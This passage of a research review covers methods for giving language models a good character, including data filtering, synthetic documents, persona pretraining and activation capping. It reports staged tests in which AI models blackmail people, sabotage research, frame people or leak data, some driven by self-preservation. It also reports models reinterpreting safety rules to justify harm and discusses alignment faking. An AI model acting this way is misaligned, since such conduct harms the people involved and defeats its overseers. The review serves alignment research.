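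*Believe It or Not* (2025) similarly found that clear signs that a document was false weakened the model's belief in its claim only when the claim was egregious. The model could easily spot the disclaimer when asked whether the document was trustworthy, but it still came to believe the claim in training. An instruction to pretend that the content was true prevented this, but only when the training text was formatted as a chat. In that case, the model seems to have learned the claim as part of a role and kept it out of its ordinary answers.

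These findings are compatible with the success of conditional training. Korbak and colleagues gave their model the "good" marker whenever it generated text, so it only had to produce the kind of text that follows that marker. In Penman's tests, the questions didn't mention the label, so the model had to recall it.

Penman's remedy acts on the training process instead of the text. During fine-tuning, a separate module adjusts the small changes that each document makes to the model. To train the module, Penman had a copy of the model answer questions after being told that a document was fictional. The module learned to adjust the changes so that a model trained on the unlabelled document would give similar answers. It also worked on new documents, where the model called the claims fictional about nine times in ten. The method has not yet been shown to let a model learn from examples of bad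 conduct without copying them, because the tests covered only factual claims. They also used fine-tuning, not a full pretraining run.

How a text presents its speaker can also matter. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which three small models learned the same sentences in different frames, including as the model's own replies and as entries in its private record of thoughts. Both of these frames used the first person, but the private record changed the models' answers on a questionnaire by six to eight points less than the replies did. A villain's speech in a novel is even further from the Assistant's own replies, so it may affect the Assistant less than the same words in a training dialogue.

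Even a perfect label might not prevent the failures that Anthropic attributes to dramatic stories. A model can correctly identify HAL 9000 as fictional and still write as HAL when a prompt looks like the start of a thriller. A label could even strengthen the association between the character and dramatic prompts, which would make ordinary conversations safer but do little to prevent blackmail in the blackmail scenario.

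### What a model loses without fiction

Models seem to learn something about people from fiction that they learn less well from factual prose. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Both learned from 2 billion words of English, but only one learned from fiction. On Wikipedia articles that neither had seen, the model trained on fiction was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could". The study links this to a better grasp of who people are and how they persist through a text.

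This is a modest benefit in a small model, and a modern corpus has other sources of dialogue, such as forums. Standard tests may also fail to measure what fiction contributes. This was probably true of the two tests that Wettig and colleagues used to tune their data mixture.

Removing fiction would remove good characters along with bad ones. Many novels include loyal friends, patient teachers and people who resist temptation, and some science fiction includes kind robots. Tice and colleagues' filtered model may have ended up with a poorly defined character because its training data lacked text about AI, and a model trained without novels might likewise have less material from which to form a good character.

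### Conspiracy text

A filter for conspiracy theories has to distinguish text that endorses a theory from text that only discusses it. Both use the same names and phrases, so a blocklist also removes debunkings.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million tokens about one conspiracy theory, 40 million written by believers and 60 million by critics and journalists. A blocklist that removes 90% of both leaves 10 million tokens, and believers still account for 40% of them. A classifier that removes 90% of the believers' text and 30% of the rest leaves 4 million and 42 million tokens, so the believers' share falls to about 9%. The blocklist removes far more text, but only the classifier reduces the believers' share of the text about the theory that a model would be trained on.

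Without conspiracy text, a model might also fail to recognise a conspiracy theory when a user brings one up. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as their training data included more of it. The 4chan posts came from the "politically incorrect" board, where conspiracy theories are common, so this is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the amount of conspiracy writing. But the researchers tested only for toxicity, and a model can encourage a user's delusions without using toxic language.

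Rewriting seems better suited to conspiracy tracts than to novels. A rewritten tract could state the claim, explain why people find it convincing and give the evidence against it. This would keep the information without the voice of a believer who feels under attack. The rewriting model would have to distinguish false theories from true ones. Some real conspiracies, such as Watergate, sounded far-fetched at first, so a small model prompted to debunk every theory could introduce errors.

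A short warning at the top of each conspiracy tract would take less work but would probably be less effective. In *Believe It or Not*, disclaimers helped only with egregious claims. A warning might therefore stop a model from believing that lizards run the government, but do little to stop it from believing a plausible story about a hidden vaccine trial.

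## Adding text that shows the wanted character

Developers can also leave the corpus as it is and add documents about an AI they want the model to resemble. In staged tests, models trained this way were much less likely to blackmail people or sabotage work. Stories about good AIs worked well in Anthropic's experiments, but in experiments by Tice and colleagues they did much worse than other documents. It is still unclear why. Nearly all of the added text is about AIs, but one method adds comments to ordinary web pages. Its developers didn't separately measure the effect of adding comments to fiction or conspiracy pages.

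### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model further on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, such as articles, podcast transcripts and stories. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining. A short round of fine-tuning on chats usually follows, so that the model can hold a conversation. The method relies on the model's ability to learn a character from descriptions, as in the Pangolin experiment.

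Most of Anthropic's documents concern Claude's constitution, a public document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think, behave and weigh competing goals. Kutasov and colleagues describe how they produced them:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides these into several thousand subtypes. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
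3. It drafts several documents of each subtype, with the constitution in its prompt.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft.
5. A final scoring step removes documents that conflict with the constitution.

The prompts specify a range of tones, including some criticism of the constitution, but forbid any example of Claude behaving badly. They also ban common names such as Chen and Sarah to avoid repetition.

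The researchers also turned the same documents into chats in which a user asks about the Assistant's values and the Assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while the chats may instead teach a model that the Assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

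### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

In the first story experiment, the researchers gave a base model the constitution and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by it. They trained another base model on the resulting 14 million tokens of openly fictional text, fine-tuned it on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model that had only the chats. They used honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

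Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from the stories, or at least from the extra training. This supports the idea that a model's expectations about AIs affect what it does. But the comparison model received no extra documents in place of the stories, so stories about unremarkable AIs, or about kind people, might have helped too. OpenAI's follow-up to Tice and colleagues' experiment makes this a serious possibility. In that study, even a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did no worse on chat tests than one trained without extra documents.

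A second set of about 12,000 stories, with 30 million tokens in total, shows AIs with what the researchers call good "mental health". These AIs set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts and feelings, so the model learns the character's reasons as well as its actions. Many stories are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users.

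Kutasov and colleagues found that adding these stories to their earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, compared with the earlier documents alone. If the earlier documents had left a misconduct rate of 24%, adding the stories would have lowered it to between 8% and 18%.

The researchers reason that models understand characters largely through human psychology, so an AI character with healthy habits should keep them in new situations, as a healthy person would. Such stories could counter melodrama by giving the model a calm character to imitate in emotional situations. However, the reported gains are in misconduct tests, which don't show whether a model stays calm through the long, emotional conversations that caused persona drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The researchers are also unsure which feature of the stories matters, and say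 that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

A mixture of constitution documents and stories produced the largest reported reduction, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These results don't separate the effect of the stories from that of the other documents.

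A model could also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Among the experimental models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behavior separately.

#### Persistence through reinforcement learning

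To see whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They fine-tuned one only on generic chats. They also trained the other three on constitution documents, and for two of those they replaced the generic chats with specially written ones. After all four went through reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the researchers conclude that the documents and reinforcement learning worked well together.

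This is better evidence of persistence than a test straight after fine-tuning. But no version learned from stories alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of stories lasts. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, which pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. Long training on programming or business tasks, where a model might gain by cheating, would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

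### Stories that worked much less well

Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories as alternatives to the targeted positive documents from their main experiment. They added each set during midtraining to models trained on a corpus with most of its text about AI removed.

The first set contained 5,219 public-domain works of fiction, rewritten to include a kind AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second set contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity identified only by a special token. The entity behaved according to a list of principles, and the stories covered many places, periods and conflicts.

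Both sets did much worse than the targeted documents. The stories about the special entity had some effect when the researchers told the model it was that entity. It then chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. But the filter alone had also lowered that rate, so this comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

The table compares these stories with Anthropic's. The average lengths are calculated from the published totals.

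| | Anthropic's stories | Rewritten novels | Special-entity stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models, size unpublished | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Amount of text (tokens) | 14 million, then 30 million | 881 million | 346 million |
| Average length (tokens) | About 2,500 (second set) | About 169,000 | About 12,000 |
| Good character | An AI, with its thoughts narrated in the second set | An AI companion | An entity that is often not the main character |
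| Training before the test | Fine-tuning on chats | None after midtraining | None after midtraining |
| Test | Honeypot scenarios | Two-option questions | Two-option questions |

Anthropic got a clear effect from far less text, so a shortage of tokens can't explain the weak results. Tice and colleagues suggest that their stories contained too much plot, scenery and detail about other characters. Their targeted documents averaged only about 700 tokens and were almost entirely about an AI's decision. Anthropic's second set was also fairly short and described the AI's reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same model both kinds of story.

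The targeted documents also had the advantage of closely matching the test questions, while the stories mostly described less serious situations. But a close match isn't always necessary, since Anthropic's stories reduced misconduct even though they weren't about the honeypot scenarios.

Anthropic's influence-function research suggests that larger models may be better at applying a story's lesson to a different situation. A small model might learn that Huckleberry Finn's companion is loyal but nothing about how an AI should respond to its own replacement. Tice and colleagues also raise this possibility, but they tested stories on only one size of model.

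The later training could also matter. Anthropic tested its models after fine-tuning them on chats, which may have connected the Assistant with the AIs in the stories. Tice and colleagues tested base models, which had no such training. Part of the disagreement may also come from the tests, since choosing between two written options isn't the same as acting in a scenario. Training models of several sizes on both groups' stories, then running both tests before and after post-training, would help separate these explanations.

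### Documents that explain a model's values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studied how added documents affect what a model learns from later fine-tuning. A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In model spec midtraining, a pretrained model learns first from machine-written documents about the spec, then from chats that demonstrate the behaviour.

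They first used a deliberately trivial example. The fine-tuning chats expressed opinions about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. A liking for affordable things or a liking for American things could explain these opinions. The researchers wrote one spec for each explanation and trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

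The first model then preferred affordable options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. Earlier text can therefore determine which character a model adopts when several fit the same post-training equally well, although the experiment used purpose-made documents, not ordinary stories from the web.

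The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They taught the spec to two open models from Alibaba and fine-tuned them on simple conversations. The tests resembled the blackmail scenario and involved harms such as leaking data or endangering an employee. The table gives the average misconduct rates.

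| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. The conversations were very different in form from the tests, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the spec directly addressed the temptation in the tests, so the result is weaker evidence than Anthropic's story experiments about whether text showing a generally good character is enough.

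Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to behave as well as models trained without them. This advantage disappeared when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on many examples with written reasoning, because misconduct was then close to zero with or without the documents. Harder tests would be needed to show whether the documents still help after that much fine-tuning.

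A further comparison used three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations. This fits Anthropic's reason for narrating a character's thoughts, which is to teach a model why the character acts well.

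### Synthetic persona pretraining

Minder and colleagues added the wanted character much earlier. Synthetic persona pretraining, their method of inserting first-person comments into web documents, works in these steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and relationships.
2. A classifier picks out the harmful documents in the corpus. The researchers add a random sample of harmless documents with the same number of tokens, which brings the total to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus.
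3. A language model reads each document up to a random point. It writes a comment on what it has read, in the first person, and cites any relevant articles of the constitution. The comments average 53 tokens.
4. The researchers insert the comment at that point, after a marker that stands for the Assistant.
5. The new model learns to predict both the document and the comment. When it predicts the rest of the document, it can't use the comment, so the comment doesn't change how the original text continues.
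6. In post-training, the model learns from 300,000 conversations. The replies come from the same comment-writing model, follow the same constitution and use the same marker. This connects the Assistant to the persona from pretraining, which the researchers call persona binding.

The comments made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, but writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the larger model. A developer could reuse the comments for other models trained on the same corpus.

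The classifier in step 2 also makes many mistakes. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents with the highest harm score, it judged 61% of them harmless. Typical false positives included spam, source code and safety data sheets. The estimate that 5.5% of Dolma 3 is harmful is therefore probably too high, although the check didn't look for harmful documents that the classifier had missed.

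#### Gains on moral dilemmas

The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The misalignment rate is how often a model prefers an option labelled as risky, such as deception. An audit found that only 42.8% of the original risk labels were clearly correct, so the researchers used only those.

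Including the comments from the start improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, by only about 2 percentage points over an ordinary model. It improved a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, by about 18 points. The larger model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, as the researchers had intended.

The increase from 2 to 18 points suggests small experiments could underestimate the method's effect. But the larger run differed in both model size and amount of training, so it isn't clear which mattered, and two runs aren't enough to predict the effect in a frontier model. The scores also come from the probabilities a model gives to two prepared options, which the researchers used because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. A model that favours the honest option might still act differently in a long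 task.

#### When the gains shrink

The improvement on dilemmas depended on matching the post-training to the persona. The researchers compared their own conversations with ones that had the same prompts but ordinary replies. They calculated

B = (Sₘ − Sₒ) − (Vₘ − Vₒ)

where S is the alignment score of a model trained on comments from the start and V that of an ordinary model, m stands for matched replies and o for ordinary ones. Subtracting the ordinary model's gain removes whatever the better replies would have achieved without the comments. B was clearly positive on the dilemmas, so the comments helped most when post-training continued in the same voice. Using the same marker in both stages made little difference.

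In another test, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on comments still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average. This shows that something the persona learned in pretraining can reappear in the Assistant's replies. The ordinary model never cited the article, but it had no information about it.

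After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse on the dilemmas, although those trained on comments from the start still did best. Protection against harmful requests weakened more, with the success rate of such requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. The researchers haven't tested whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning.

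The wording of the comments also mattered. In small-scale tests, models trained with third-person comments or plain summaries followed the constitution only about as well as an ordinary model. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well than commenting on both. The model may need to learn how the persona responds to a wide range of text, as well as how it condemns bad behaviour.

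Synthetic persona pretraining could suit conspiracy writing and melodrama because it can add a calm comment next to an extreme passage without removing the passage. However, a politely written conspiracy essay would probably count as harmless, and only about 6% of the harmless text received comments. The researchers didn't report separate results for novels, forum arguments or conspiracy pages, so any benefit for those kinds of text is a guess.

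### When to add the text

Tice and colleagues added their positive documents throughout training for some models, only during midtraining for others, and for others in a final billion tokens after midtraining, half of which came from positive documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the article questions.

| Positive documents | Tokens added | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
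|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| During midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 | 14 |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 | 9 |

After post-training, adding the documents in a final burst gave about nine tenths of the benefit of adding them throughout, with less than a tenth of the added text. A developer could therefore try several versions on an existing model without repeating pretraining. Adding the documents only during midtraining was less reliable and gave about half the benefit without a system prompt. The base model's score didn't predict this, because it had been better with midtraining than with documents added throughout.

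Minder and colleagues found a larger advantage for starting early. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end. At the larger scale, the early model's misalignment rate on the dilemmas was about 19 points lower. The late model did no better than an ordinary one on the dilemmas and kept the ordinary model's values, but it resisted harmful requests at least as well as the early model.

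These results are compatible, partly because the two groups tested different things. Tice and colleagues' documents and questions both dealt with how AIs behave in dangerous situations, and late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI should do there. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to unfamiliar cases, and it may need to have connected the persona with many kinds of text to do that. Their late model's resistance to harmful requests fits this explanation, because both the comments and the post-training dealt directly with harmful material.

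The groups also added the text differently. Tice and colleagues trained their early models on eleven times as many positive documents as their late ones, so their comparison mixes timing with quantity. Minder and colleagues kept the comments the same, but their early model learned them along with the documents, while their late model learned them in a separate stage that trained only on the comments. This difference could have affected the result regardless of timing.

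The effect of timing may also depend on scale. At the smaller of Minder and colleagues' two scales, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Late additions can work in much larger models, as they did with Anthropic's stories and the spec documents, but neither project tested the same text early in pretraining. To settle the question, researchers would have to add the same documents in equal amounts, early for one model and late for another, and use the same post-training and tests for both.

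Tice and colleagues give another reason to add the text before post-training begins. A model might acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognise that it is being trained, and pretend to be aligned to protect that goal. This is less likely if its values are already close to the intended ones. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and it applies as much to adding the text late in midtraining as at the start of pretraining.

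### Objections

A model that knew only admirable stories about itself might be unprepared for its own faults. None of these methods quite creates this problem, because they usually leave the older stories in the corpus. Tice and colleagues came closest with a model trained on filtered data plus positive documents, which did about as well as the unfiltered version. Their documents also describe the harmful action that the AI rejects, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the good choice.

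A different problem with Anthropic's documents is that they could teach a model a false description of itself. Their instructions rule out examples of Claude behaving badly, and some documents present good conduct as an observed fact about Claude. In the best of the blackmail experiments, a model trained on this kind of text still chose blackmail in 19% of runs. Such a model could sincerely describe itself as trustworthy even where that was wrong, and its answers about its own character would then be poor evidence of how it behaves. *Believe It or Not* shows that training on documents can make a model accept false claims, and there is no obvious reason why claims about the model itself would be an exception.

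Someone also has to decide which character is admirable. The drug-trial dilemma sets honesty against care for patients, and Minder and colleagues' constitution influences which one a model puts first. The cheese experiment shows that this influence can be hard to see, because the fine-tuning chats alone contain nothing about politics. A company or government could use the same method to promote its own interests. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use such techniques, and they leave open which values to choose. Publishing the constitution and the added documents, as Minder and colleagues did, lets outsiders check what a model was taught, but it doesn't settle who should choose the model's values.

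The added text may also slightly reduce general ability. Tice and colleagues' models trained with positive documents averaged 45% to 47% across seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. The largest drops were on easy science questions, from 85% to 74%, and on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%, both in the model that had the documents throughout training. Models trained with negative documents averaged 46% to 49%, so the good behaviour in the positive documents probably didn't cause the loss. The loss could have come from adding any text to a corpus already tuned for several of these tests, or from chance variation between single training runs. Minder and colleagues saw a small drop only in their larger models that learned the comments in a separate final stage, and they couldn't rule out chance either.

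## Post-training and control of the running model

Post-training can fail to keep the model in its Assistant persona because it covers too few kinds of situation, or because later training weakens its effects. Developers can write better training examples, give the Assistant a more definite character, or adjust the model's activations while it runs. These methods can work even if nobody knows whether the model learned its other characters from novels, forum posts or essays about AI, so their success is not evidence of where those characters came from.

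### The pull of pretraining

A language model may tend to return to its pretraining behaviour under further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) called this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing data. A model of limited size can't fit every dataset perfectly, so it gives priority to the largest. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the effect on each older dataset follows the rule

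F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔKᵢ is how much worse the model now matches it, and F is the strength of the disturbance, which is the same for every dataset. The rule resembles the one for springs joined end to end, in which the stiffest spring stretches least. Tice and colleagues' models, for example, learned from 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during fine-tuning on dialogues. If the rule held exactly, further training would disturb what they learned from the dialogues nearly 140 times as much as what they learned before. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions about the data, so this figure is only an illustration.

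Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they fine-tuned models on a dataset in three equal portions, saving a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Imitating an earlier copy produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were large (0.167 against 0.235) and others negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The error may have been lower only because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, and none of the copies was the pretrained model.

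In the second test, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretraining behaviour. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These tests measured the tone and safety of short answers, not whether a model kept a consistent persona.

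In Tice and colleagues' larger test, harmless further training left the models' misalignment rates mostly unchanged, which is evidence against a strong general pull.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, agree that models rebound, but argue that the strength of the effect depends on how varied the earlier training was. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound at one point in a reply is

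R = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

Here p is the probability that the reply will turn out well, aᵢ is the probability that token i comes next in good replies, and bᵢ is the same probability for bad ones. A negative R pulls the model towards worse behaviour. The sum of squares is 1 if the next token is always the same and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. Suppose p is 0.9 and the bad replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. R is then −0.89 if the good replies all start with the same token, and −0.08 if they are also spread evenly over ten. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose the habit of refusing more easily than one that varies its wording.

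To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed template to a set with deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety training faster, even when the next round of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Tice and colleagues' post-training used over two million varied conversations, which may be why their models remained stable. This comparison is speculative because Huang and colleagues studied only small models and limited fine-tuning.

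In the same experiments, models with emergent misalignment also recovered after a few steps of training on good answers, but a few steps of bad training brought the misalignment back. Models relapsed faster if their first round of bad training had been longer, even when they had behaved equally well before the second round. A simple pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this, because these models differed only in their training history.

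*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies elasticity to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted do the most to return it to its pretraining behaviour. If so, developers could check a new dataset for those examples before training on it.

### Training on ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail largely to narrow coverage, and tried to fix it by training on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically, but this worked surprisingly badly. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing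 someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| No additional examples | 22 |
| AI resists temptation (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| AI resists temptation and reasons about its values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1 |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1 |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting | 19 |

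To get the better transcripts, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both the ordinary and the better transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations in the better ones. In one ordinary transcript, it analyses a damaged propeller and a rival system but gives little thought to why sabotage would be wrong.

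The advice examples differ more from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion. To produce them, Kutasov and colleagues divided Claude's constitution into sections and generated a difficult situation for each, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work. Claude drafted the user's request and revised it. It then wrote an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrote the answer to fit. When Claude didn't revise the request, misconduct was 2%, about the same as with the full process. It was 19% when Claude didn't rewrite the answer, so the dilemmas alone helped little.

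The researchers conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right. Comparing the two sets of transcripts supports this, because the action was good in both. The rewriting result is harder to interpret, because a rewritten answer may contain better reasons but may also give better advice or match the constitution's tone more closely.

A model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on scenarios like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, which the blackmail test alone would not have revealed.

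Variety also helped in reinforcement learning. One experiment added unused tools and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests, with some of the prompts written to make the request seem acceptable. The gain was small, but it required no scenarios in which the model acted on its own.

### Character training

Companies also train their assistants to have particular traits, such as curiosity or warmth, but they publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a method that anyone can inspect. They tried it on three open models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters and gave each one 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The method has three steps:

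1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One for the humorous persona reads, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers them normally. Preference training then teaches the second model to favour the first kind of answer.
3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on these texts, which fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

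To test stability, the models were told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from each reply. Models given a persona by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Personas created by activation steering were stable in two models but not in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B. Character training was the most reliable method on average.

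A second test began with a reply from the model as it was before character training. The user then said "Tell me more", and the character-trained model continued the conversation. This put the generic assistant's voice into the context, much as an unwanted character's voice might enter a long conversation. On a scale where 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly, the fully trained models scored between 0.86 and 0.95. Models trained without the reflections and self-conversations scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

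These results support the idea that post-training can change which character a model treats as its own. But the second test lasted only two turns and contained no emotional pressure, so it doesn't show that a trained character would withstand the conversations that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The method can also make a bad character stable, as it did with the malicious persona.

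Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious persona, whose constitution encouraged misleading answers, reduced general ability, but their figures are slightly less favourable. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one, though its score on a common-sense test rose by more than ten points.

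### Inoculation and steering during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers need to train on data that contains an unwanted trait. With inoculation prompting, they include in each training example an instruction to show the trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model did not show emergent misalignment when tested without a system prompt or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

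The mixture formula may explain this. If the prompt already makes a malicious speaker likely, the bad code is less surprising, so training on it raises that speaker's probability less in other contexts. This would also explain Marks and colleagues' report that insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment when the user explicitly asks for it.

However, the model still learns the trait. In the same experiment, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. Inoculation therefore protects the default persona but leaves a misaligned one that a suitable prompt can bring out. A user might bring it out by accident when mentioning code security.

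Anthropic tried the reverse combination in its work on blackmail, putting an instruction to be ruthless before examples of very good behaviour. This reduced misconduct more than the same examples did without the instruction. The model learned to behave well despite the prompt.

Steering during training works much like inoculation but changes activations instead of the prompt. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, pushed a model towards an unwanted trait while it learned from bad examples, then stopped the push when training ended. Since the push already supplied the trait, fitting the examples required the model to learn less of it. Tice and colleagues describe inoculation prompting and activation steering as the state-of-the-art defences against emergent misalignment. But Maiya and colleagues note that several groups, including Chen's, found that scores on standard tests fell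 as steering got stronger.

Both methods require developers to know which trait they want to suppress. That is easy for malice in deliberately insecure code, but it would be harder for the suspicious manner of a conspiracy writer, which might appear in a dataset without anyone thinking to look for it.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues proposed a way to limit persona drift while a model is running. Activation capping measures how far the model's activations point towards the Assistant and corrects them only when the value is too low. At each chosen layer, it makes the change

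h ← h + max(0, τ − h · v) v

where h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 10 and the current value is 4, capping adds 6 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the value is 12, it changes nothing. Ordinary steering would push in both cases.

Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ at the 25th percentile of values from 912,000 samples of their models answering questions as the Assistant or in other roles. They report that this threshold is close to the average for the Assistant's own replies. If so, capping would also slightly adjust many ordinary replies. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once.

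Capping made Qwen's replies more measured when Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about a new theory of AI sentience. It is one of the few remedies researchers have tried on a conversation that resembled conspiracy writing.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that setting the floor at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and general ability. It also reports that thresholds set with English text do not transfer to other languages. In a language where the model's normal activations lie below the English floor, capping would alter them even when the model was behaving normally. Where they lie well above it, the model could drift some distance before capping took effect. A developer would need to set the floor separately for each language, and perhaps for each kind of task.

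Capping leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the cap is easy to adjust. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the cap.

### Persona unlearning

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's parameters so that it would not adopt a given persona even on request. They worked with six open models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), impolite, apathetic and evil. They also defined a desirable counterpart for each persona, such as a respectful persona to replace the impolite one.

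The original model answers the same questions under instructions to play each persona, and the researchers keep 400 pairs of answers. The average difference in activations gives a direction for the unwanted persona. They then train the model on two goals at once. The first lowers its position along that direction when a prompt asks for the bad persona, by penalising

max(0, sᵗ − sᶜ + m)

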